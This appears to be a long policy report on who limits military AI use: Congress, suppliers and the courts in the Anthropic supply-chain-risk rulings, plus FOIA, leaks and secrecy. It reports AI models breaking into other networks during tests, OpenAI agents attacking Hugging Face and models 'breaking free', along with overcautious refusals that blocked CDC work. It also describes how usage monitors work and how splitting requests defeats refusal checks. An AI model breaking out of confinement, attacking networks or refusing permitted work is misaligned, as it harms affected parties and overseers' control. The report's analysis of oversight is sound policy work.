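Congress can make rules that neither agencies nor their suppliers can change alone. It debates these rules in public, and they bind both. In the location-data case, a company's ban only keeps its own model out of the programme, and the agency could use a competitor's model or modify an open one. A law requiring a warrant to buy the data would apply whatever software the agency used, and it would not need to mention AI.

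OpenAI now leans towards this answer. The company wrote in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that its role was to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". It supported legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses, but did not propose any wording. In November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking which military uses the company wanted Congress to regulate. Amodei says that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, which is also an argument for changing the law.

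The obvious objection to letting Congress decide is delay. Congress took well over a decade to end the bulk collection of phone records. Until it acts, officials decide in practice. Legislators would also struggle with the words that troubled the negotiators, such as "mass" and "autonomous".

Advocates of legislation can answer that Congress passes the NDAA every year, so it does not have to settle everything at once. It could set rules for purchased data before it defines an autonomous weapon. Members have already proposed statutory limits on military AI.

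Congress has the best claim to set the final limits, because only its rules are both public and binding on everyone involved. But this does not oblige suppliers to accept every lawful use until Congress acts. If a company refuses to build profiles of citizens, Congress can still permit such profiling, and the government can still look for another supplier. The company cannot, however, guarantee that the government will respect its limits after delivery.

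### Enforcing a limit on a classified network

A supplier can enforce a limit by suing or cancelling the contract, by training the model to refuse, or by monitoring how the customer uses the model. Secrecy weakens all of these methods.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to discover the breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and described the company's usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". A supplier that suspected a breach would have little evidence, and much of it would be classified.

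Even asking how the military uses its technology can be risky for an AI company. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael later cited an executive's question about a sensitive operation abroad as a reason to fear that Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. Suppliers that know about this dispute may avoid asking similar questions.

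An advantage of training a model to refuse is that the supplier does not need to monitor users. OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International that it designs its commercial models not to assist mass domestic surveillance and other serious abuses. But a model's refusals can depend only on the information it receives. If an agency asks for one profile at a time, each request may look like part of an ordinary investigation, and the model has no way to detect that the requests together amount to mass surveillance.

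Refusals also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A developer can study and correct such failures on an open network, but on a classified one it may never see the prompts that the model wrongly refused or that tricked it into complying. Because Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they let anyone use it.

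The law now also makes it riskier to train restrictions into a model. The appeals court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, as FASCSA uses the term, by doing so, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Written limits alone are hard to enforce, but building them into a model can become a reason to exclude its developer.

Monitoring would reveal patterns that refusing individual requests does not, such as a million similar requests. Anthropic's Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the company cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. OpenAI claims to have stronger monitoring. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests), and its engineers with security clearance work alongside the military. It said in February that this would let it "independently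 verify" that nobody had crossed its red lines.

Outsiders have little evidence to test that claim. The expert Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI's staff meaningfully involved in sensitive work. A cloud-only rule also does not exclude autonomous weapons, because a model in a data centre can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. A weak or jammed connection would make this harder, but a system that selects targets at headquarters does not have to run on the drone.

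OpenAI concedes in its July principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. If a cleared engineer did see a forbidden use, secrecy rules would restrict whom she could tell, and might bar her from telling most of her own managers. Her employer would then have to decide whether to confront a valuable customer.

By August OpenAI was describing its role more modestly. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) says the company does not and should not oversee the government. OpenAI promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to public oversight bodies, and plans to test tools that let their reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a decision. The reviewers would keep their findings within government, so OpenAI and the public might not learn from them whether the red lines had been crossed.

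## What courts will review: the two Anthropic rulings

Judges usually have to explain their decisions in public, while reviewers inside the government can keep their findings secret. Judges can also cancel government decisions they find unlawful. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and challenges under each law go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026. It won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington, D.C., in September.

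### How judges review a national security decision

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on challenges to federal agencies, judges ask whether Congress gave the official the power to make the decision, whether the official took the steps the law requires, and whether the reasons fit the evidence. They do not ask whether the decision was wise. The Constitution sets further limits. Anthropic relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which usually means fair notice and a chance to respond.

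An agency can fairly easily show that it had adequate reasons. It fails if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that its own evidence contradicts. A mistaken decision can still pass this test. Judges mostly look at the administrative record, the file of documents behind the decision, so it is harder for officials to invent better reasons after someone sues.

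Judges also defer to the executive on national security, giving extra weight to officials' predictions of danger because officials have expertise and secret information that judges lack. But deference has limits. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court wrote that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

### Two laws with similar wording

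Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. In 2012 the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". FASCSA came later and covers more conduct. A supplier challenging an exclusion under FASCSA must petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

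| | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | NDAA for fiscal year 2011 | Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
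| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |

In both cases, Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and the government had no evidence that the company planned sabotage. The government lost under section 3252 because a supplier that argues openly about a contract is not an "adversary" plotting sabotage. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that reading of section 3252, but it held that "any person" could present a risk under FASCSA, even one with no hostile intent.

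### Judge Lin's rulings in San Francisco

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It blocked the section 3252 designation, President Trump's instruction that every agency stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. Lin (2026) specified that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, which would have suspended the injunction during the appeal.

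On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Otherwise, the law would hardly limit the defence secretary.

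Hegseth had also skipped steps that section 3252 and the Pentagon's regulations require. He had to decide that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered. He sent the committees six identical letters without that explanation. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

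Lin then found that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. Michael finished the four-page memorandum justifying it the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. No earlier government record contained a supply-chain concern about Anthropic. The government's account also changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes, and the government eventually told the court that it was not really concerned about live access to the model.

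The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and its lawyers argued that he therefore could not have meant what he wrote. Lin rejected this argument, partly because the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly by declining to renew contracts with companies that disobeyed.

For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without the speech. Lin relied on the officials' own words, including a memorandum in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

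The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this freedom did not apply, because banning a company's products across the government and telling other businesses to avoid the company go far beyond ending a contract. When she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, he would not answer yes or no.

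Anthropic also won on due process, because the government had labelled it a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. Lin thought a response might have mattered. Michael assumed in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could easily have corrected him.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his powers as president, because the company had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none at all.

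Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and made the injunction permanent. Cancelling the designation alone would not have stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's instruction or guarded against further retaliation. The Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic in the usual ways.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious from the start. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case, but they agreed to hear it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

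At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September they ruled for the government, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

#### Risk without malice

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" in FASCSA must mean malicious manipulation because it appears in a list of hostile acts. The majority disagreed. The wording gives some support to both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "or otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and data theft, and readers normally take such a phrase to cover similar acts.

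The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. This is stronger deference than accepting an official's prediction about a threat. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), by contrast, judges reviewing ordinary regulations have had to decide for themselves what an unclear law means.

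Because the majority read the law broadly, it needed only to find Hegseth's concern reasonable. Steptoe reports that the majority cited Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

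The evidence for that danger is weak. The refusals came from Claude's commercial version, the objection was one executive's question, and nothing in Lin's findings suggests that anyone had tried to stop the use. But a refusal during an attack could lead to deaths even if the model's developer meant no harm. The majority's concern is therefore real, although a bad test result would have been better evidence for it than a contract dispute.

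Both courts accepted that Anthropic could not access a deployed model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that for the majority it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply new versions. The same would be true of any frontier developer. Lin had given more weight to the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run before they accept a new version.

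Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the ruling could reach far beyond AI. The firm asks whether supply-chain risks would include a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company that threatened to cut off a customer for not paying. The logistics example seems unlikely because FASCSA concerns information technology. The cloud example is more worrying because cutting off a service could disrupt a military system, just as a model's refusal could.

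#### Alternatives and missing notice

Like section 3252, FASCSA allows an exclusion only if less restrictive measures are not reasonably available. The majority found that the Pentagon had shown this, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion under section 3252 because she found only standard phrases in the record and no discussion of actual alternatives, such as removing Claude through ordinary procurement rules.

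FASCSA also requires the government to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. The Pentagon did not do so, but the majority called this a harmless error because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and its answers had not changed Hegseth's mind. On the constitutional claim, the majority accepted that the government had to act urgently because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

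This reasoning makes the right to advance notice much weaker. An official who has publicly announced a decision is less likely to change it than one still considering it, so a later refusal to change course is weak evidence of what an earlier response might have achieved. Lin applied a stricter test to the missing steps under section 3252, declining to call their omission harmless while there was any doubt about its effect.

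#### Speech or contract terms

The courts disagreed about retaliation even though the same First Amendment applied in both cases, so the wording of the two laws cannot explain the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had harmed the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm, and concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

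The order of events gives the majority some support. Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract term before he imposed it, so he could have had the same reason to act even if Anthropic had refused privately.

But Michael's memorandum listed the company's public statements among the reasons for its higher risk level, so a finding of no connection at all is hard to accept. It would have been easier to defend a finding that the refusal alone would have led to the designation, but the government had also undermined that argument. It told Lin's court that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contract rights, and Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the term.

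The two courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the social media posts in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth barred contractors from dealing with it. The petitions in Washington concerned the narrower FASCSA designation. That difference may explain part of the disagreement, but the memorandum still refers to the press.

#### Henderson's dissent

According to Steptoe, Judge Henderson read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, so she would have found the designation unlawful. Her reading would keep the law focused on saboteurs and spies. It would also prevent the Pentagon from using FASCSA against a well-meaning supplier whose product was dangerously unreliable, though the Pentagon could still stop buying the product.

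### What remains in force

The FASCSA designation is still in force. Anthropic's victory in California does not cancel it, because the two laws are independent. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal her August ruling, but National Law Review reported no further action in the California case after the Washington decision.

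The FASCSA designation affects military contractors mainly when they use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A contractor's accountants can generally keep using Claude for unrelated business. According to Mondaq's analysis, contractors do not have to remove anything until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. As of mid-October, the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, a step it must take to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe.

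On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. That argument is hard to accept, because the ruling lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who mean no harm. Appeals courts rarely grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make this one more likely to succeed than most.

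### What the lawsuits achieved

The lawsuits made the government explain itself. Anthropic did not see the documents behind the section 3252 designation until after it sued. The government then filed the whole administrative record on the public docket, so anyone could read Michael's memorandum and compare it with his emails. Under questioning, officials dropped their most alarming claim, that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The congressional committees, by contrast, had received Hegseth's incomplete letters in March and had not asked for more information.

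Judges are also independent of the Pentagon and its suppliers and can impose consequences, but they are less well placed to understand the technology. Lin relied largely on sworn statements from Anthropic's staff about how Claude works. The government did not rebut them, but a court in a closer case might need an expert who worked for neither side.

The courts were slow by the standards of AI development. Lin issued her final ruling about 25 weeks after the designations of 3 March, and the D.C. Circuit ruled about 29 weeks after them. A leading AI model keeps its position for a median of seven weeks, so the lead would change roughly four times over either period. Lin's injunction took only 23 days, which shows that judges can act quickly when a company has lawyers ready and urgent losses to prove. But the injunction did not suspend the FASCSA designation, and by the time the D.C. Circuit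 ruled, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers.

Neither court decided whether any military use of AI was safe or lawful. The courts had no reason to ask whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, whether an agency could build profiles from purchased location data, or whether officers had used AI properly in Iran. Even if Anthropic had won both cases, the Pentagon could still have bought another company's model with no limits on its use beyond the law.

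### Why people affected by secret uses may not get a hearing

Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it and could estimate its losses. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Someone whose phone is one of a million in a secret profiling programme has probably suffered an invasion of privacy, but she does not know about it and cannot prove it.

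The Supreme Court applied this rule to surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, human rights groups and media organisations argued that the government would probably intercept their conversations with people abroad. Some had paid to travel and meet contacts in person instead. The Court ruled five to four that they had no standing because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". It added that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen.

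A leak can solve this problem. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed a secret court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was one of those customers, so it could show that the government had collected its records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the collection programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

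Relatives of people killed in a strike can easily show an injury, but courts may still refuse to decide their case. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a lawsuit over two men killed by an American drone in Yemen because it considered the decision to strike a "political question", which judges leave to the president and Congress. In the hypothetical strike on the family shelter, relatives might therefore lose before the court examined how a model had ranked the building.

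The state secrets privilege can end a case even when a plaintiff has standing. It lets the government withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The head of the department must personally consider the matter before formally claiming the privilege. A judge then decides whether to accept the claim, sometimes without seeing the evidence. If the case cannot go on without the secret material, the judge dismisses it.

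The modern rule comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows sued over the crash of a military plane that was testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without showing it to the judge. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures. The families said it contained no military secrets, but an appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005.

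The government can also use the privilege in a lawsuit against a private company. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had helped plan the flights on which the CIA secretly took them to countries where they were tortured. The government intervened and claimed the privilege. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five, although much of the programme was already public. People who sued a frontier developer over a classified use of its model could lose in the same way.

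Secrecy can also prevent suppliers from getting a ruling. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), manufacturers whose contract to build stealth aircraft had been cancelled by the Navy argued that the government had withheld knowledge they needed to build the planes. The Supreme Court held that judges could not resolve this claim without exposing state secrets, so it left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. If OpenAI accused the Pentagon of crossing a red line on a classified network, a court might be unable to decide who was right.

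## What secrecy hides and how the public finds out

People can't sue over a secret use of AI, or vote out officials for approving it, until they learn about it. According to *Business of Military AI*, a report by the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, military AI has had "minimal transparency", while industry leaders have gained more say over how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees it.

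### Existence, terms, performance and use

An agency can keep secret that a contract exists, what its terms are, how well the system performs, or what staff use it for. Disclosing some of these facts could do much more harm than disclosing others.

Announcing that a contract exists is usually safe. The Pentagon itself named the eight suppliers for its classified networks in May 2026, although it did not immediately answer a question from Army Times about the financial terms (*Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, 2026). Disclosing a contract with a company that makes a single specialised tool is riskier, because it might show an adversary which of its systems an agency is trying to break into. A contract for a general-purpose model reveals much less, because almost any office could use one.

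Publishing rules on use is also low-risk and can improve the rules. After OpenAI released clauses from its agreement in February, critics questioned the safeguards, and within days the parties to the agreement had extended the surveillance clause to purchased data, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. An adversary gains nothing from reading such a clause. Yet the Pentagon did not release the contract language when Hegseth made "any lawful use" standard policy, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Publishing technical annexes is riskier, because a description of a network's defences could help someone attack it.

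Performance is harder to disclose safely. An enemy who learned that a targeting model often mistakes covered lorries for buses would cover its lorries. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to withhold detailed error rates, but much less reason to withhold who tested a model, when, and whether it passed. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how the Pentagon had vetted the four frontier developers' models before the awards, an official replied that the Pentagon would assess opportunities and risks during the prototyping work. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute points out in its *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that some experimental contracts may not require testing or risk assessment at all. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Pentagon is withholding a bad result or never ran the test.

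Current uses need the most protection, because they can reveal targets, methods and sources of intelligence, but some are harmless to describe. In November 2026 an official at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, said its specialists had built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of the war with Iran. One summarised a day of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five hours of staff time. The official said many details of other tools were classified. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* found no independent confirmation of these numbers.

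### Contract databases and AI inventories

The government's public spending databases list the supplier, the amount and a short description for most unclassified awards. The Pentagon's entries appear after a 90-day delay, and classified contracts are generally absent.

Even a public entry may go unnoticed. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" with the military's cyberwarfare command. The contract had paid OpenAI about 75 per cent more than the Pentagon had committed under the company's famous $200 million agreement, but hardly anyone had written about it. Readers must log in with a government account to see the record. Poulson also reports that a security researcher planted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI in the data to expose a weakness, and that they were still there after he reported it. Investigators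 therefore cannot assume every entry is genuine.

AI use-case inventories are closer to what the public needs. Under a 2020 executive order and a 2022 law, most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of how they use AI, and the 2024 lists contained more than 1,700 uses. But the rules exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, and they exclude national security systems at other agencies. The public can therefore read about a civilian department using a chatbot to sort letters, but not about a military unit using the same model to rank targets.

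In October 2024 the Biden administration told national security agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI internally. Such a list can help inspectors with security clearances, but voters can't see it. The exemption from public listing is also broader than secrecy requires, because the Pentagon could publicly list the unclassified paperwork that staff do on GenAI.mil without revealing any operation.

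Another law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, requires agencies that take advice from outside panels to announce the panels' meetings and, in most cases, open them to the public. In September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons and technologies, and named Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey of the arms company Anduril and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich as co-directors. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November. They allege that the Pentagon published no charter or meeting notices and that the panel's members have a financial interest in the recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*. The Pentagon declined to comment. The panel is due to report on 28 January 2027, which could be before a judge decides whether it should have met in public.

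### How FOIA works in practice

Under FOIA, an agency ordinarily has 20 working days to answer a request, after which the requester can sue. The agency may withhold properly classified information, internal deliberations, and anything that another statute protects. One such statute lets the National Security Agency withhold almost any information about its activities. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that records exist if the answer would reveal a secret.

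A separate exemption covers companies' trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to use by holding that the government doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A company's information can qualify if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. When companies seek other transaction agreements, a looser type of Pentagon contract, another law keeps their proposals, business plans and confidential technical information private for five years, by which time the model in question would be long obsolete.

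FOIA also covers only records that the government holds, so it doesn't cover a developer's internal tests of a military model unless an agency has obtained them.

Requests for records often yield little. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than $100,000, then answered a request about the work with page after page completely blacked out. In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the National Security Agency for records on its use of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *ACLU Sues NSA, Defense Department for AI Spy Program Records* (2024). Mealey's reported that in June 2025 the parties to two lawsuits over AI at the Pentagon and the NSA were still negotiating or exchanging documents. The ACLU's case was probably one of the two and, if so, had lasted 60 weeks by then.

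### What The Intercept obtained

The Intercept asked the Pentagon for the final, signed documents, excluding drafts, of its contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and on 8 September 2026 it reported on more than 400 pages.

The pages cover the prototype agreements of July 2025 and later amendments. Only OpenAI's papers cover a move onto the classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for equivalent papers from the other companies when it published. The Pentagon had blacked out many passages. Readers therefore learned more about the 2025 agreements than about the classified work that followed.

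Some of the strongest statements about these contracts come from people interpreting them, not from the text.

| Subject | Contract documents | Critics' reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" | Engineers are helping to build systems for surveillance, targeting and killing (Sophia Goodfriend, University of Cambridge) | The clause is broad enough for targeting, but also for logistics |
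| Information | All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision | The relationship is "surprisingly intimate" (The Intercept) | Engineers need to know about a mission to build a useful tool for it |
| Risk forecasts | Developers help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" from new models | Companies take over decisions about risk that belong to democratic bodies (Khlaaf) | Companies advise and officials decide |
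| Refusals | A disputed document asks for "minimal refusal rates" | The model would have few or no safeguards (Khlaaf) | The Pentagon wants fewer mistaken refusals |

The text supports the claim that the companies sold more than software. On the risk forecasts, Khlaaf notes in The Intercept that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. This makes her doubt that the two companies are fit to design safeguards for others.

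#### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The phrase comes from a version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. None of the released documents is marked as a draft.

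OpenAI says that the released version was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" in the FOIA release.

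A Pentagon representative later said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording. The Pentagon's statement would be true even if the two sides had signed the wording in February and later replaced it. Publishing the signed P00003 would show whether OpenAI agreed to it, but OpenAI has not provided the complete contract. The evidence so far shows that the Pentagon wanted the wording, which OpenAI confirms, but not that OpenAI accepted it.

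It is also unclear what the phrase means. ChatGPT refuses to help plan specific attacks or select targets, so a military planner would need a model that refuses less. Models sometimes refuse by mistake, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with Claude. But "minimal" sets no lower limit on refusals. If a model almost never refused, only the contract and the supplier's monitoring would be left to enforce OpenAI's red lines, and both are weak on a classified network.

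### Leaks

Leaks inform the public much faster than FOIA does. The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. By 7 March, *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) had reported that US forces were using Anthropic's models in it, citing two anonymous people familiar with the technology. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reworked their surveillance terms but had not yet formally signed them.

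But anonymous sources choose what to reveal, and both sides in a negotiation have reasons to talk to reporters. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of whether an Anthropic executive had raised concerns after the Maduro raid. Readers could not check either account without documents.

People who leak classified documents also risk prison. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, was sentenced to 45 months in 2021 for giving a reporter documents about drone strikes. The Espionage Act does not let defendants argue that disclosure served the public interest. Prager reports in *The Intercept Sues Pentagon Demanding 'True' Casualty Figures From Trump's Iran War* that a judge in March blocked Hegseth's attempt to bar reporters from seeking information that the Pentagon had not authorised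 for release.

### Who protects a whistleblower

US law protects some people who report wrongdoing, but what it protects depends on who employs them and whom they tell.

**Government staff.** The Whistleblower Protection Act lets most civilian employees report illegality, gross waste or a serious danger to public safety without punishment. They can go to the press only if the information is unclassified and no law forbids its release. Intelligence agency staff have separate and generally weaker rules, which direct them to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

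Whistleblowers at Pentagon contractors are protected if they report to certain recipients, including a member of Congress, an inspector general, the GAO or a Pentagon official who oversees the contract. The press is not on the list. It is less clear whether the protection covers other transaction agreements, because the statute refers to contracts and grants.

An OpenAI engineer with a security clearance might see the Pentagon break one of the company's red lines. If the use is lawful, she may be reporting only a breach of contract, not a violation of law. She would have to argue that the use was an abuse of authority or a danger to the public, and she would be risking her clearance, and with it her job, on that argument.

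**Other company employees.** No general federal law protects AI developers' employees who report a danger when their company has broken no law. California's 2025 frontier AI law protects some of them, mainly those who manage the most serious risks. Companies can also discourage former employees from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise the company.

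### The unpublished safety measures of August 2026

On 5 August, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while the companies proposed ideas that would keep their federal contracts going.

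Some of this secrecy is sensible. A public description of how a company confines its agents could help a thief, or a later model trained on it, get around the barriers. But publishing the names of the companies, the risks the measures address and the body that checks them would help neither. Without these facts, Congress and the public cannot judge whether the measures are strict or merely enough to protect sales. The lawmakers' complaint also concerns whether the commitments will last, since a private understanding may bind nobody once the officials who made it leave.

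### Operations or embarrassment

Officials usually defend secrecy as a way to protect operations. Critics reply that it also protects officials and companies from embarrassment. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. But readers of a redacted document cannot tell from a blacked-out passage whether officials withheld it to protect an operation or for one of these forbidden reasons.

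The formerly secret memorandum and emails released through Anthropic's lawsuit damaged the government's case but did not describe any operation. The same is true of the passages The Intercept has quoted from the 2025 agreements. Both examples support the critics, but they are a biased sample because the government releases what it considers safe and withholds the rest.

The war's casualty figures are a harder case. The Intercept sued in November 2026 after the Pentagon missed the legal deadline on five FOIA requests about them. On 9 November the official count stood at 23 service members dead and 867 wounded. Prager reports that it had always left out more than 200 sailors treated for cuts or smoke inhalation. Iran could use precise figures to judge how well its attacks worked, which is an operational reason for some delay. But the Pentagon already publishes totals, and that reason does not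 account for unexplained changes to them.

Officials can also publish selectively. The Transportation Command official who praised the 33 new tools said about half were still in use. The others may have failed or been temporary. If the public hears about successes from officials but learns of failures only through leaks, it will get a poor idea of how reliable military AI is.

Both claims about secrecy are therefore partly right. The risk of operational harm is a good reason to hide current uses and detailed weaknesses, but a poor reason to hide contract limits. Only someone with access to the full text, such as a judge, can separate the two page by page.

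### A minimum public record

The Pentagon could avoid many of these disputes by publishing a short, standard record for every AI contract. Parts of such a record are already public for OpenAI's agreement, but some of them are public only because the company chose to release them or because they came out through a lawsuit.

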